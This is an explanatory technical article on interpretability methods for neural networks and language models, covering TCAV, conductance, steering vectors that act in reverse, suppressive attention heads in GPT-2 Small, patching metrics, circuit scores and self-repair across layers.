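Kim and colleagues compute such a share for stripes and "zebra" with a method called TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors). A high score is weak evidence by itself. If all the layers after the chosen one were linear, the derivative would be the same on every image, and almost any direction, even a random one, would score exactly 0 or 1. Kim and colleagues therefore trained each concept's direction repeatedly, typically 500 times with different random images for contrast, and kept the concept only if its scores differed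 consistently from 0.5. In one layer of an image classifier, this test rejected a high score for "dotted" on zebras.

The method also helped explain errors in a model that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. Aneurysms had a fairly high score for grade 1, although doctors associate them with a higher grade. This fits the model's tendency to mistake grade 1 for grade 2.

A derivative describes only a small change at the current activation. Neuron conductance, which Dhamdhere and colleagues proposed in 2018, adds up derivatives along a path instead. It starts from a baseline input x′, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line to the actual input x. At each step it multiplies the derivative of the output F with respect to the hidden unit h by the change in h:

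conductance = ∫ (∂F/∂h) · (dh/dα) dα, with α running from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input

The conductances of all the units in a layer add up to F(x) − F(x′). In the two-unit network, the conductance of h₂ is −1 · (h₂(x) − h₂(x′)), which is positive whenever h₂ is lower at x than at the baseline x′. The sign of the conductance therefore describes the unit's contribution relative to the baseline, and can differ from the sign of the derivative.

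The factor dh/dα made a large difference in experiments. An earlier measure, internal influence, averages the derivatives along the same path without it. Dhamdhere and colleagues compared both measures with the effect of removing filters from a network that judges the sentiment of reviews. Over 100 texts, the effect of removal had an average correlation of 0.88 with conductance and −0.43 with internal influence. On their image classifier, the correlations were 0.79 for conductance and 0.49 for internal influence. Dhamdhere and colleagues attribute the negative correlation to the missing factor, part of which was mostly negative in the sentiment network.

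They also recorded the sign of the conductance for all 256 filters in the sentiment network on about 4,000 texts. Very few filters had positive conductance on some texts and negative conductance on others. So the direction of a unit's contribution can be stable across inputs in a real network. However, this network had only one small hidden layer between the filters and the output, which limited how much later units could change that direction.

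### An average of zero with strong effects behind it

XOR shows how unstable the direction can be. Let a and b be two activations, each 0 or 1 with equal probability and unrelated to each other, and let the output be

y = a + b − 2ab

This is 1 if exactly one of the two activations is 1. The derivative with respect to a is 1 − 2b, so b determines its sign.

| a | b | y | Derivative of y with respect to a |
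|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The average derivative, the correlation between a and y, and both coefficients in a regression of y on a and b are all zero. These zeros make a look irrelevant, but changing a changes the answer on every input. If b were 1 on only 45% of inputs, the average derivative would be +0.1, which would look like a weak positive effect.

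Half of the derivatives here are positive, which shows that the sign varies, provided one also checks that the derivatives are large. But TCAV's significance test would discard such a unit, because it treats a score of 0.5 as no relationship. The remedy is to examine the whole distribution of derivatives and look for what separates the positive ones from the negative ones. In this example, splitting the inputs by b gives a derivative of exactly +1 in one half and −1 in the other.

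### Steering vectors that act in reverse

Research on steering vectors provides the best data on how often signs vary in language models. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to make a behaviour more likely. They usually compute it by averaging the model's activations on texts that show the behaviour and subtracting the average on texts that do not. The vector is therefore derived from correlations, but adding it is an intervention, so its effect on each input has an interventional sign.

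Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested steering vectors in two chat models, Llama-2-7b and Qwen-1.5-14b, on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions. Most sets concerned one trait or opinion, such as short-sightedness. For each question, they added the vector at seven strengths, from −1.5 to +1.5 times its normal size, and recorded the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer. They fitted a line to the seven results. A negative slope means that adding the vector makes the model favour the behaviour less on that question, an effect they call anti-steerability. In several sets, almost half of the questions had a negative slope.

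Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured the share directly. Write Δm for the change in the logit difference when the vector is added at normal strength. Their measure is

P(Δm < 0),

a counterpart of the TCAV score for a full-sized step, counting reversals instead of successes. In Llama-2-7b-Chat, the vectors increased the logit difference on average, but about a third of all test questions moved the wrong way. The share ranged from 3% to 50% across 36 sets of questions, so the average sign is a good guide for some behaviours and nearly useless for others.

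### Why the signs vary

The format of the questions is part of the explanation. Tan and colleagues found that a vector's effect often depended on whether the desired answer was labelled A or B, or was "Yes" or "No". Suppose that adding a vector raises the logit difference by 0.5 because of the behaviour it represents, and also raises the logit of B relative to A by 1. The logit difference rises by 1.5 if the desired answer is B and falls by 0.5 if it is A. If the desired answers are split evenly between A and B, the average effect is positive, but half of the questions move the wrong way. As in the XOR example, the sign depends on a second variable, which here is the letter of the desired answer.

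Tan and colleagues had already balanced the letters and the "Yes" and "No" answers when they computed the vectors, so balancing the data does not solve the problem. The format explained much of the variation in some sets of questions, but left most of it unexplained in others. The two models' average slopes were also strongly correlated across the sets (0.77), which suggests that how well steering works depends largely on the behaviour and the questions used to define it.

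Braun and colleagues looked for an explanation in the activations. The steering vector is the average of the differences in activations between paired contrasting answers. When the individual differences pointed in similar directions, the vector had a larger effect and fewer questions moved the wrong way. The same was true when the activations for the two kinds of answer were further apart along the vector, relative to their spread. Changing the prompts used to compute the vectors made less difference. Seven types of prompt produced vectors with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but none clearly worked better than the others.

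*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis that extends this work, concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. This is plausible and would make the derivative along any one direction vary between inputs. But the evidence consists of correlations across 36 sets of questions in one layer of one model. A set that mixes several distinct behaviours could produce the same pattern even if the model represented each of them along a straight line, a possibility that Tan and colleagues also raise.

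The thesis also reports that the two kinds of activation separate completely along other directions, even for behaviours that are hard to steer. This is weak evidence, because those directions were chosen using the same 1,000 activations that they were then used to separate. Each activation in this model has 4,096 numbers, and in so many dimensions a flat boundary can separate almost any two groups of 500 points.

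Poor separation can't explain every reversal, however. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) found vectors that detect a concept very well but suppress it when added. This is the closest known counterpart in language models to h₂, which correlates positively with the output but lowers it. They tested the outputs of individual attention heads in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B on five concepts, including refusal, truthfulness and wealth-seeking. One vector in Qwen scored a text showing wealth-seeking higher than a text without it 97% of the time. Yet adding more of this vector always made the model choose wealth-seeking answers less often, over the range of strengths at which the model still worked properly.

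Unlike the vectors that Tan and colleagues studied, these have a reversed average effect, so averaging over inputs reveals the problem and changing the vector's sign can fix it. To find inverted vectors, Torop and colleagues added each vector and measured whether later heads that also detect the concept then registered more or less of it. Classifying a vector as inverted when they registered less was 82% accurate on a sample of 45 inverted and 45 regular vectors. Torop and colleagues describe this response as a symptom, not an explanation. Confounding of the kind in the two-unit network is one possible cause, but they did not test for it.

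Torop and colleagues searched for the three strongest inverted vectors for each model and concept, so the 45 examples don't show how common inversion is. Their test of inference-time intervention gives a better indication. This standard method adds vectors, all with the same sign, to the heads that best detect a concept. Reversing the vectors with a negative result improved steering in 27 of 30 experiments, by between 0.9% and 138%. The three failures were all in Qwen.

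## Attention heads that lower the correct answer in GPT-2 Small

Torop and colleagues could tell that some heads' vectors work in reverse, but not why. Two suppressive heads in GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, are much better understood. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found them while studying how the model completes a sentence that starts "When Mary and John went to the store" and continues "John gave a drink to". The task is called indirect object identification because the correct next word, "Mary", is the indirect object of "gave".

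Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 examples, the logit of the correct name was on average 3.56 higher than that of the repeated name, and it was higher in 99.3% of them. The correct name's average probability was 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model on the same task, presumably lower because the correct name must have a higher logit than every other word, not just the repeated name.

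The researchers looked for a circuit, meaning a subset of the model's parts that does most of the work on a task. Theirs has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. A head attends to a word when it gives that word a large weight in its weighted average, and the main steps of the circuit depend on which words the heads attend to:

1. Duplicate token heads, active at the second "John", detect that this name has occurred before.
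2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, "John") carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes later heads attend less to "John".
3. Name mover heads attend mostly to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its logit.

Other heads help detect the repetition, and some take over only if the name movers are removed. The last group lowers the logit of "Mary". It consists of heads 10.7 (head 7 in layer 10, counting from zero) and 11.10, which Wang and colleagues called the negative name movers.

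S-inhibition heads increase the logit difference in favour of "Mary" by reducing attention to "John". They are easily mistaken for suppressive modules. An answer from GPT-5, reproduced in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), incorrectly states that these heads suppress the logit of the subject's name. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) supports the original account. It splits the model's weights into simpler components and finds that S-inhibition head 8.6 sends a name-suppressing signal that changes where name mover 9.6 attends.

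### Direct logit attribution and path patching

Direct logit attribution measures how much a head's output adds to the logit difference. If h is the vector that the head adds at the last position, and W_U[Mary] and W_U[John] are the output weights for the two names, the attribution is

h · (W_U[Mary] − W_U[John]) / s.

The number s comes from layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean from the final vector and divides the result by a measure of its size. Subtracting the mean is linear, so researchers can do it separately for each head's output. Layer normalisation then multiplies each entry by a learned weight, which they can build into W_U in advance. Only the division is difficult to split between heads, because s depends on the whole final vector, so researchers usually keep s at its value in the normal run. For example, if the difference between the two sets of output weights is (1,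 −1), a head adds (−3, 1) and s is 2, then the head's attribution is −4 / 2 = −2, so the head is suppressive.

Dividing by s can't change the sign of an attribution, because s is positive. But removing a head also changes s, so the head's effect as measured by removal can have the opposite sign from its attribution. Suppose all the parts together contribute 20 before the division and s is 5, so the logit difference is 4. One head contributes +1 of the 20, so its attribution is +0.2. If removing it reduces s to 4.5, the logit difference rises to 19 / 4.5 = 4.22, even though the head's attribution is positive. This can happen when a head's output is large but mostly unrelated to the two names, so small attributions are less reliable than large ones.

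Wang and colleagues left out the division when they computed each head's score for a name. They had tried to approximate the effect of the normalisation, but this was complicated and gave similar results. To find the heads in the first place, they used path patching, a kind of activation patching that changes a head's effect along chosen routes only. To test the route from a head to the logits, they

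1. ran the model on the original sentence and stored the output of every head,
2. did the same for a version of the sentence with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to",
3. ran the original sentence again with the tested head's output taken from the new version and all other heads fixed at their original outputs, and
4. recorded the change in the logit difference between "Mary" and "John".

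Path patching holds the other heads fixed but lets the feed-forward blocks and layer normalisation change. Its "direct" effect therefore includes routes through later feed-forward blocks, which direct logit attribution leaves out. The two methods also use different baselines, so a head that promotes "Mary" by the same amount whatever names are in the sentence has a positive attribution but no effect in path patching.

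Of all the heads tested in this way, only a few in the last layers had a large effect. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 greatly reduced the logit difference, so these heads support the correct name. Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 greatly increased the logit difference.

### How large the negative effect is

The researchers also measured the effect of removing heads from the circuit by replacing each head's output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. Averages over the original sentences would have preserved the information that one name is repeated, which the task requires.

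| Heads removed from the circuit | Logit difference | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.62 | |
| 11.10 | 3.13 | +0.51 |
| 10.7 | 3.27 | +0.65 |
| 10.7 and 11.10 | 4.07 | +1.45 |
| Name mover 9.9 | 2.26 | −0.36 |
| All four S-inhibition heads | 0.24 | −2.38 |

Together, the two negative heads reduce the logit difference by more than a third, from 4.07 to 2.62. The exact figures are uncertain because elsewhere in the paper the intact circuit has 87% of the full model's logit difference, or about 3.10. With that baseline, every change would keep its sign, but removing both heads would raise the difference by 0.97, and removing only 11.10 would raise it by just 0.03.

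The logit difference alone doesn't show that these heads act on "Mary", so Wang and colleagues tested what a head would write if it attended to a single name. They took the model's internal vector for the name, multiplied it by the matrix that the head applies to whatever it attends to, and converted the result into logits. A head's copy score is the share of cases in which the same name was among the top five logits. All three name movers scored above 95%, while the average head scored below 20%. For the negative heads, they first reversed the sign of the matrix, so a high score means the head strongly lowers the name it attends to. These heads scored 98%, compared with 12% for an average head.

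### What the sign changed

Ranked by absolute effect, heads 10.7 and 11.10 would look like two more name movers. They are active at the same position as the three name movers, attend to the same name and have some of the largest effects on the output. The sign shows that the three name movers raise the correct name's logit, while 10.7 and 11.10 lower it, partly cancelling the increase.

Wang and colleagues speculated that training may produce heads that oppose the right answer because they help the model to hedge, as the training loss heavily penalises confident mistakes. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct word. Suppose the model raises its probability for one word from 90% to 99%, with the rest going to a single alternative. The loss falls by ln(0.99 / 0.90) = 0.10 if the word is right, but rises by ln(0.10 / 0.01) = 2.30 if the alternative is right.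 The extra confidence therefore lowers the average loss only if the word is right more than 96% of the time.

The negative heads' role also appears to extend beyond names. On random sequences of tokens repeated twice, where the correct next token is the one that came next the first time, these heads again lowered the correct answer.

### Copy suppression

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 10.7 on OpenWebText, a public imitation of the model's training data. They concluded that its main role is to lower a word that earlier layers already predict and that has appeared before in the text. Their example is "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war":

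1. Earlier layers predict a word that is already in the text, here "love".
2. Head 10.7 attends back to the place where "love" appeared.
3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which makes other words, including "war", more likely.

The same process explains the head's behaviour on the name task. The name movers predict "Mary", which appeared earlier in the sentence, so 10.7 attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit. The copied word is the right answer here, but in "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess Adobe" it would be another "Adobe", and lowering its logit helps the model predict "passwords".

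McDougall and colleagues tested the last step using the model's weights. If the head attended only to one token t, the change in all the logits would be

W_U · W_OV · e(t),

where e(t) is the model's vector for t after its first feed-forward block and W_OV is the matrix that the head applies to what it attends to. For 84.70% of the tokens in the vocabulary, t itself was among the ten that this calculation lowers the most. The exceptions were often function words such as "of" and "the". On real text, the share was 78.24% of the cases in which the head gave a token more than 10% of its attention. Sometimes the head lowered a variant of the word even more than the word itself, such as "prison" after attending to "prisons".

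They tested the attention step in a similar way. A head's attention to a token depends on a score, which they calculated for every pair of a predicted token p and an earlier token t:

W_U[p] · W_QK · e(t)

Here W_QK is the matrix that determines where the head attends. For 95.72% of predicted tokens, the earlier token with the highest score was the same token. The match was much weaker when the researchers replaced W_U[p] with e(p), the vector for a token already read, so the head responds to what the model is about to predict. They needed this test because GPT-2 Small uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to convert its final vector into logits, which meant the head could have been matching similar vectors.

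### The share of the head's behaviour explained

To estimate how much of the head's behaviour this accounts for, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else the head does. They split its output into the parts that come from each earlier token and replaced most of these parts with their averages. They kept only the parts from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was most strongly predicting at that point. From each of these, they kept only the component that lowers the logit of the token it came from. They then compared the model's predictions with those of the intact model, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

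share explained = 1 − D_kept / D_removed

D_kept is the average divergence when only copy suppression remains, and D_removed is the average divergence when mean replacement removes the head's whole direct effect. The result was 76.9%. Restricting only what the head writes, without limiting which tokens it responds to, gave 81.1%. Although the divergence has no sign, this restriction determines the effect's sign because the remaining output can only lower the attended token. So most of the head's direct effect on predictions comes from lowering tokens it attends to.

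The 76.9% figure is less impressive in comparison with other heads, because the same restrictions preserved more than half of the effect of many others in the last three layers. The share explained was only 45% when the researchers measured the absolute change in loss. A stricter test, which let the head's attention depend only on how strongly the model was predicting each earlier token, preserved 25% of the effect. Allowing for variants of a word and adjusting the attention for each token raised this to 61%.

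Copy suppression also doesn't always help. Head 10.7 reduces the loss on average, but it increases the loss on almost as many words as it reduces it. The sign of its effect on performance therefore varies from word to word, but its effect on the word it attends to is nearly always negative. Saying that head 10.7 lowers words the model is about to copy is accurate much more widely than saying that it lowers the correct answer, which is true for the name task.

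The hedging hypothesis, that the head curbs overconfidence, remains open. Removing the head's direct effect turned the model from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident, which fits the hypothesis. McDougall and colleagues point out that this may be a side effect, and that the head may instead have formed to stop earlier layers from naively repeating words, but they did not study how it developed.

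Other models also have suppressive heads. In GPT-2 Medium, the two heads that most clearly passed the attention test were among the three most negative heads on the name task. In the larger Pythia models, the same kind of operation can support the correct answer. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examined one important head in each of three fully trained Pythia models and found that each head attends to the repeated name ("John" in the example) and lowers that name's logit.

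Copy suppression may not explain every suppressive head. A head that works this way should attend strongly to the label it lowers, but in Wang's 2026 study of labelled number pairs, the suppressive heads attend less to the labels in the examples than the supporting heads do, by 9 to 17 percentage points. However, this comparison doesn't separate attention to the correct label from attention to the other one.

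### When probability hides a suppressive head

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, showed that the choice of metric can determine whether an experiment finds the negative heads. They changed the second "John" in each sentence to "Mary", so that the correct answer became "John". Then they restored one head's output from the original sentence and measured how far this moved the model back towards "Mary". Restoring the output should raise the probability of "Mary" for a supporting head and lower it for a negative head.

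But after the names were swapped, the average probability of "Mary" was only 0.03. A probability can't fall below zero, so no head could lower it by more than 0.03. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean effect of all heads. The mean was 0.003 and the standard deviation 0.015, so the threshold for a suppressive head was

0.003 − 2 · 0.015 = −0.027.

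To reach the threshold, a head had to reduce the correct answer's probability by a factor of ten, from 0.03 to 0.003. Head 11.10 reduced it only to 0.008, so the experiment did not detect the head.

In log-odds, the fall from 0.03 to 0.008 is a change of −1.34, which is substantial. A head that changed the log-odds by +1.34 would raise the probability from 0.03 to 0.106. Its effect of +0.076 would be nearly five standard deviations above the mean. So two heads with equally strong effects in opposite directions can get very different results. (This treats the averages as if they came from one sentence, but the asymmetry is the same for any low starting probability.)

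How much the metric matters depends on how the researchers alter the sentence:

| Change to the sentence | Probability of the original answer | Negative heads found using probability | Negative heads found using logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the second name | 0.03 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Add random noise to the second name's vector | 0.13 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Use three unrelated names | 0.0005 | 0 of 2 | Still detectable |

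Random noise leaves more room for the probability to fall, but it can give the wrong sign. With noise, head 0.10 appeared harmful under both probability and Kullback–Leibler divergence, although it normally helps by detecting that a name is repeated. The head is in the first layer, so it receives the noisy vector directly, and its normal attention pattern largely disappeared. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend swapping names and measuring the logit difference.

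Another solution is to patch in the opposite direction. On the original sentences, "Mary" has a probability of 49%, so it has plenty of room to rise when a suppressive head is removed. The logarithm of the probability would also work on the swapped sentences, since it has no lower limit. For head 11.10, the logarithm would fall by about 1.3.

### When logit difference hides which answer moved

Logit difference has no floor, but it doesn't show which of the two logits changed. These three modules all reduce it by 1:

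| Module | Change in "Mary" | Change in "John" | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers the correct name | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Raises the wrong name | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Raises both names | +1 | +2 | −1 |

A head can reduce the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" by lowering "Mary" or by raising "John", and only the first suppresses "Mary". This ambiguity affects the swapped-name experiment. In the swapped sentence, the name movers predict "John", so a negative head presumably lowers "John". Restoring the head's original output would then stop it from lowering "John" and make it lower "Mary" instead. Both changes reduce the logit difference, so the size of the reduction overstates how much the head lowers "Mary".

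Damage to the model can also look like support for the correct answer. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patch which makes the model less certain of everything will reduce the wrong answer's advantage. Suppose the logit difference is +3.5 on the original sentence and −3.5 on the swapped one. If a patch into the swapped run simply halves all the logits, the difference becomes −1.75. Researchers often report results as a fraction of the gap between the two runs, and on that scale the patch would appear to restore

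(−1.75 − (−3.5)) / (3.5 − (−3.5)) = 25%

of the model's performance, although it carries no information about "Mary".

Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the logit or log-probability of each answer separately. A single logit has an arbitrary zero point, so it helps to first subtract the average logit over the whole vocabulary. The copy score is a further check for the negative name movers, because it shows that they lower the logit of whichever name they attend to.

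### How circuit scores treat suppressive parts

A circuit's score usually compares its performance with the full model's, but suppressive parts make this comparison misleading. Suppose a model's supporting parts add 5 to the logit difference and its suppressive parts subtract 1.5, for a total of 3.5. A circuit that includes only 70% of the support and none of the suppression also reaches 3.5, so it matches the model perfectly despite being incomplete.

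Wang and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared their full circuit with a simpler one that left out the negative heads and the backup heads. The full circuit's logit difference was 0.46 away from the model's, while the simpler circuit's was only 0.1 away. To expose omissions of this kind, they removed the same heads from both the circuit and the model and checked whether the two still behaved alike. The simpler circuit did clearly worse on most of these tests. However, when they searched for sets of heads whose removal would make the circuit and the model behave differently, they found a gap of up to 3.09 even for the full circuit.

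Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, addressed the problem by using two scores. Their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark tests methods for finding circuits on four tasks, including indirect object identification. Both scores use the circuit's faithfulness:

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

Here m is the logit difference, and "empty" means a model in which every part has been replaced. A circuit that performs as well as the model has f = 1. One that leaves out suppressive parts can have a higher value. The benchmark computes f for circuits of many sizes, where k is the fraction of the model's connections in the circuit, and combines the results in two ways:

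CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures performance, so higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) measures how far the circuit's behavior is from the full model's, so 0 is best. An f of 1.4 therefore improves the circuit's CPR but worsens its CMD.

The two scores also require different ways of choosing parts. Suppose a model has three parts whose effects add up: A contributes +3, B +1 and C −2. The full model's logit difference is 2, and the empty model's is 0.

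| Order in which parts enter the circuit | f with one part | f with two parts | f with all three | Average f | Average distance from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By signed effect: A, B, C | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| By absolute effect: A, C, B | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.33 |

Signed ranking adds the suppressive part last, which gives better performance. Absolute ranking adds it earlier and stays closer to the model. Mueller and colleagues accordingly used signed effects to build circuits for CPR and absolute effects for CMD. Their results for GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification include the following:

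| Method | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|
| Patching each connection separately | 2.30 | 0.02 |
| Approximating the patches with gradients averaged along a path | 1.85 | 0.03 |
| Training a mask to keep the model's predictions | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Random choice of connections | 0.25 | 0.75 |

A circuit that matched the model at every size would have a CPR of 1, so a score of 2.30 means the partial circuits averaged more than twice the full model's logit difference. That makes sense if the aim is to find what supports the correct answer, but such circuits describe the model's normal behavior poorly. The trained mask scores much worse than patching on CPR, yet both methods find circuits that closely match the model.

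CMD doesn't completely solve the cancellation problem, because a circuit of a given size can still leave out equal amounts of support and suppression. Testing many sizes makes this less likely to go unnoticed. Mueller and colleagues also trained a small model with a known circuit to check directly whether each method ranks the right connections highest. On a scale where 1 is perfect, patching each connection separately scored 0.28, below the 0.44 for random choice, while the best method scored 0.81. They suggest patching may have done poorly on some models because they had to run it on fewer examples, and because testing connections one at a time doesn't reliably predict their joint effect.

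The benchmark has a private test set and public leaderboards for both scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a competition based on the benchmark, the most effective approaches to finding circuits combined several methods or filtered out parts whose contributions were unstable. Such filtering can remove noise, but it could also remove a module that strongly raises the correct answer on some prompts and strongly lowers it on others.

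## Modules whose removal is compensated by later layers

Later layers respond to a module's output, and if their response opposes the module's direct effect and is larger than it, the module's total effect has the opposite sign from its direct effect.

Suppose a module adds 1.0 to a logit, and its presence makes a later head subtract 1.4. The rest of the network contributes 3.0, so the logit is 3.0 + 1.0 − 1.4 = 2.6. Without the module, the later head subtracts nothing and the logit rises by 0.4, to 3.0. To separate the two effects, one has to control the module and the later head independently:

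| Module | Later head responds as if the module were | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 2.6 |
| Removed | Present | 1.6 |
| Present | Removed | 4.0 |
| Removed | Removed | 3.0 |

Write y(a, m) for the logit when the module's activation is a and the later activations are m. If b replaces a, the later activations change from m(a) to m(b). Then

direct effect = y(a, m(a)) − y(b, m(a)) = 2.6 − 1.6 = +1.0

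indirect effect = y(a, m(a)) − y(a, m(b)) = 2.6 − 4.0 = −1.4

total effect = y(a, m(a)) − y(b, m(b)) = 2.6 − 3.0 = −0.4

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) uses these definitions but subtracts in the opposite order. The direct and indirect effects sum to the total effect here because contributions to the logit are additive. In a transformer, this holds exactly only if the normalisation scale stays fixed.

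The direct effect of +1.0 measures what the module writes, so it is useful for finding which parts of the network promote an answer. For someone who plans to delete the module, the total effect of −0.4 is the relevant number, because deleting the module will make the answer more likely.

Some modules have no direct effect on the output, so that effect has no sign. Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, told Llama 3.2 1B to answer exam questions as, for example, a "good student" or an "Asian student". They chose questions that the model answered correctly as one persona and incorrectly as another, then copied activations from the correct run into the incorrect one. The early feed-forward layers had a large total effect on the correct answer, but only layers near the end of the network had any direct effect. Direct logit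 attribution would therefore have missed the early layers' effect.

### Compensation in Chinchilla 7B

McGrath and colleagues measured both effects in a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that require recalling a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played professionally. They calculated each attention and feed-forward layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer. Then they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured how much the logit changed.

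For most prompts and layers, removing a layer did less damage than the loss of its direct effect alone would have done, even though removal may also disrupt later layers. To find out why, McGrath and colleagues compared the direct effects of all the later layers before and after each removal, and found two kinds of compensation. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer. They call this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. The second kind involved late feed-forward layers, which often lower the leading answer's score in the intact model. When an attention layer that promoted the answer was removed, they lowered the score less.

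In the middle layers, the two kinds of compensation together restored about 70% of the lost logit. If later layers restore a fraction c of a direct effect, then

total effect = (1 − c) · direct effect.

If c is 0.7, a direct effect of +1.0 becomes a total effect of +0.3, which has the same sign. The sign reverses only if c is greater than 1, as in the example above, where c is 1.4. McGrath and colleagues estimated c by regression and found values below 1 at every layer after the thirteenth, so the typical module in this model keeps its sign. These values are averages, so the sign could still reverse on individual prompts.

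Removing an attention layer that adds 1.0 to the answer's logit can leave the logit unchanged for two reasons. A backup layer that is normally idle may add 1.0 after the removal, or a later layer may always subtract whatever the attention layer adds, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure. The attention layer supports the answer in the intact network if the compensation comes from a backup, but under erasure the later layer cancels its contribution. To tell the two cases apart, one can measure the later layer's direct effect on the logit in the intact network, which is zero for a backup layer and −1.0 for an erasing layer.

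Heimersheim and Nanda compare backup to an OR gate, in which either of two parts is enough. Removing one part has little effect because the other remains. They recommend starting instead from an altered prompt on which neither part works, then restoring one of them. This shows the part's support for the output, which removing it would miss. It doesn't solve the problem of erasure, because a later layer can cancel the restored contribution too.

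Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout might explain the backup heads in GPT-2 Small, since training with randomly missing units favors redundancy. Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because later layers also compensate in Chinchilla 7B, which was trained without it.

### Self-repair of single attention heads

Removing a whole layer is a drastic change, and factual prompts are a narrow sample of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads on ordinary text instead, replacing each head's output with its output on unrelated text. They defined self-repair as

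self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect.

For example, if a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Averaged over a million tokens, many heads in Pythia-1B showed partial self-repair, as did many later heads in models of other sizes and families. Results for individual tokens varied greatly. On some tokens, self-repair exceeded the direct effect, so removing a head that promoted the correct token raised that token's logit. For some heads in Pythia-410M, the direct effect on a token barely predicted the effect of removal. A head's average total effect can therefore have the same sign as its direct effect even though the signs often differ on single tokens.

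Part of the self-repair came from the final normalisation step, because removing a head often shrinks the divisor and so enlarges the remaining contributions. If S is the divisor before removal and S′ the divisor after it, and no later layer responds,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · original logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect.

If the original logit is 15 and S/S′ is 1.02, removing a supporting head raises the logit whenever the head's direct effect is below about 0.29.

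Rushing and Nanda found this reversal in Pythia-160M. No attention or feed-forward layer in this model can respond to a head in the last layer, because the last feed-forward layer runs in parallel with that head. Yet setting one such head's output to zero sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head's direct effect was positive. For another head in the same layer, they checked the 2% of tokens on which it had the largest direct effect. The divisor fell on all of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with zero, on 98.75% when they replaced it with its mean, and on 90.66% when they replaced it with outputs from other text.

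A reversal of this kind is weak evidence about the head's role, since a smaller divisor moves every logit further from the average. Rushing and Nanda suggest replacing the head's output with something other than zeros, or keeping the divisor fixed during removal. They estimate that normalisation compensates for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect, but call this a rough guide because the ratios are so noisy.

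Rushing and Nanda also traced erasure to individual neurons. For a head just before the last feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M, the strongest compensating neuron usually lowered the correct token's logit in the intact model and lowered it less when the head was removed. The layer as a whole nearly always raised that logit, so testing only the whole layer would have missed this neuron's suppressive effect. The compensating neurons also differed between prompts, and even the most frequent one was among the ten strongest on only 16% of the tokens examined. Researchers therefore can't prevent compensation by switching off the same few neurons every time.

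### Corrections without any removal

Self-repair is a response to an intervention that doesn't occur in normal use, but later layers also correct earlier ones in ordinary runs. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares the vectors that layers add to the residual stream, using about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven families of open models, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer's vector tended to point partly opposite to the previous layer's. The cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' vectors averaged about −0.2 and went as low as −0.4. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show this pattern.

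A cosine similarity of −0.2 is a long way from a reversal. If two layers write vectors of the same length, it means that the second cancels 20% of what the first wrote. But the average hides large differences between directions. Patrawala and colleagues used derivatives to estimate how the second layer responds to a small change along each of many directions in its input. If its response is λ times the change, then

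remaining change = (1 + λ) · original change.

The values of λ clustered around −1 and +0.5 along the directions in which the first layer wrote most strongly. The second layer therefore cancelled some of the first layer's output completely and increased other parts by half. A sign reversal would require a λ below −1, such as the −1.4 in the opening example. The cluster around −1 suggests that cancellation is more typical than reversal, although these figures cover only the next layer, not the final logits.

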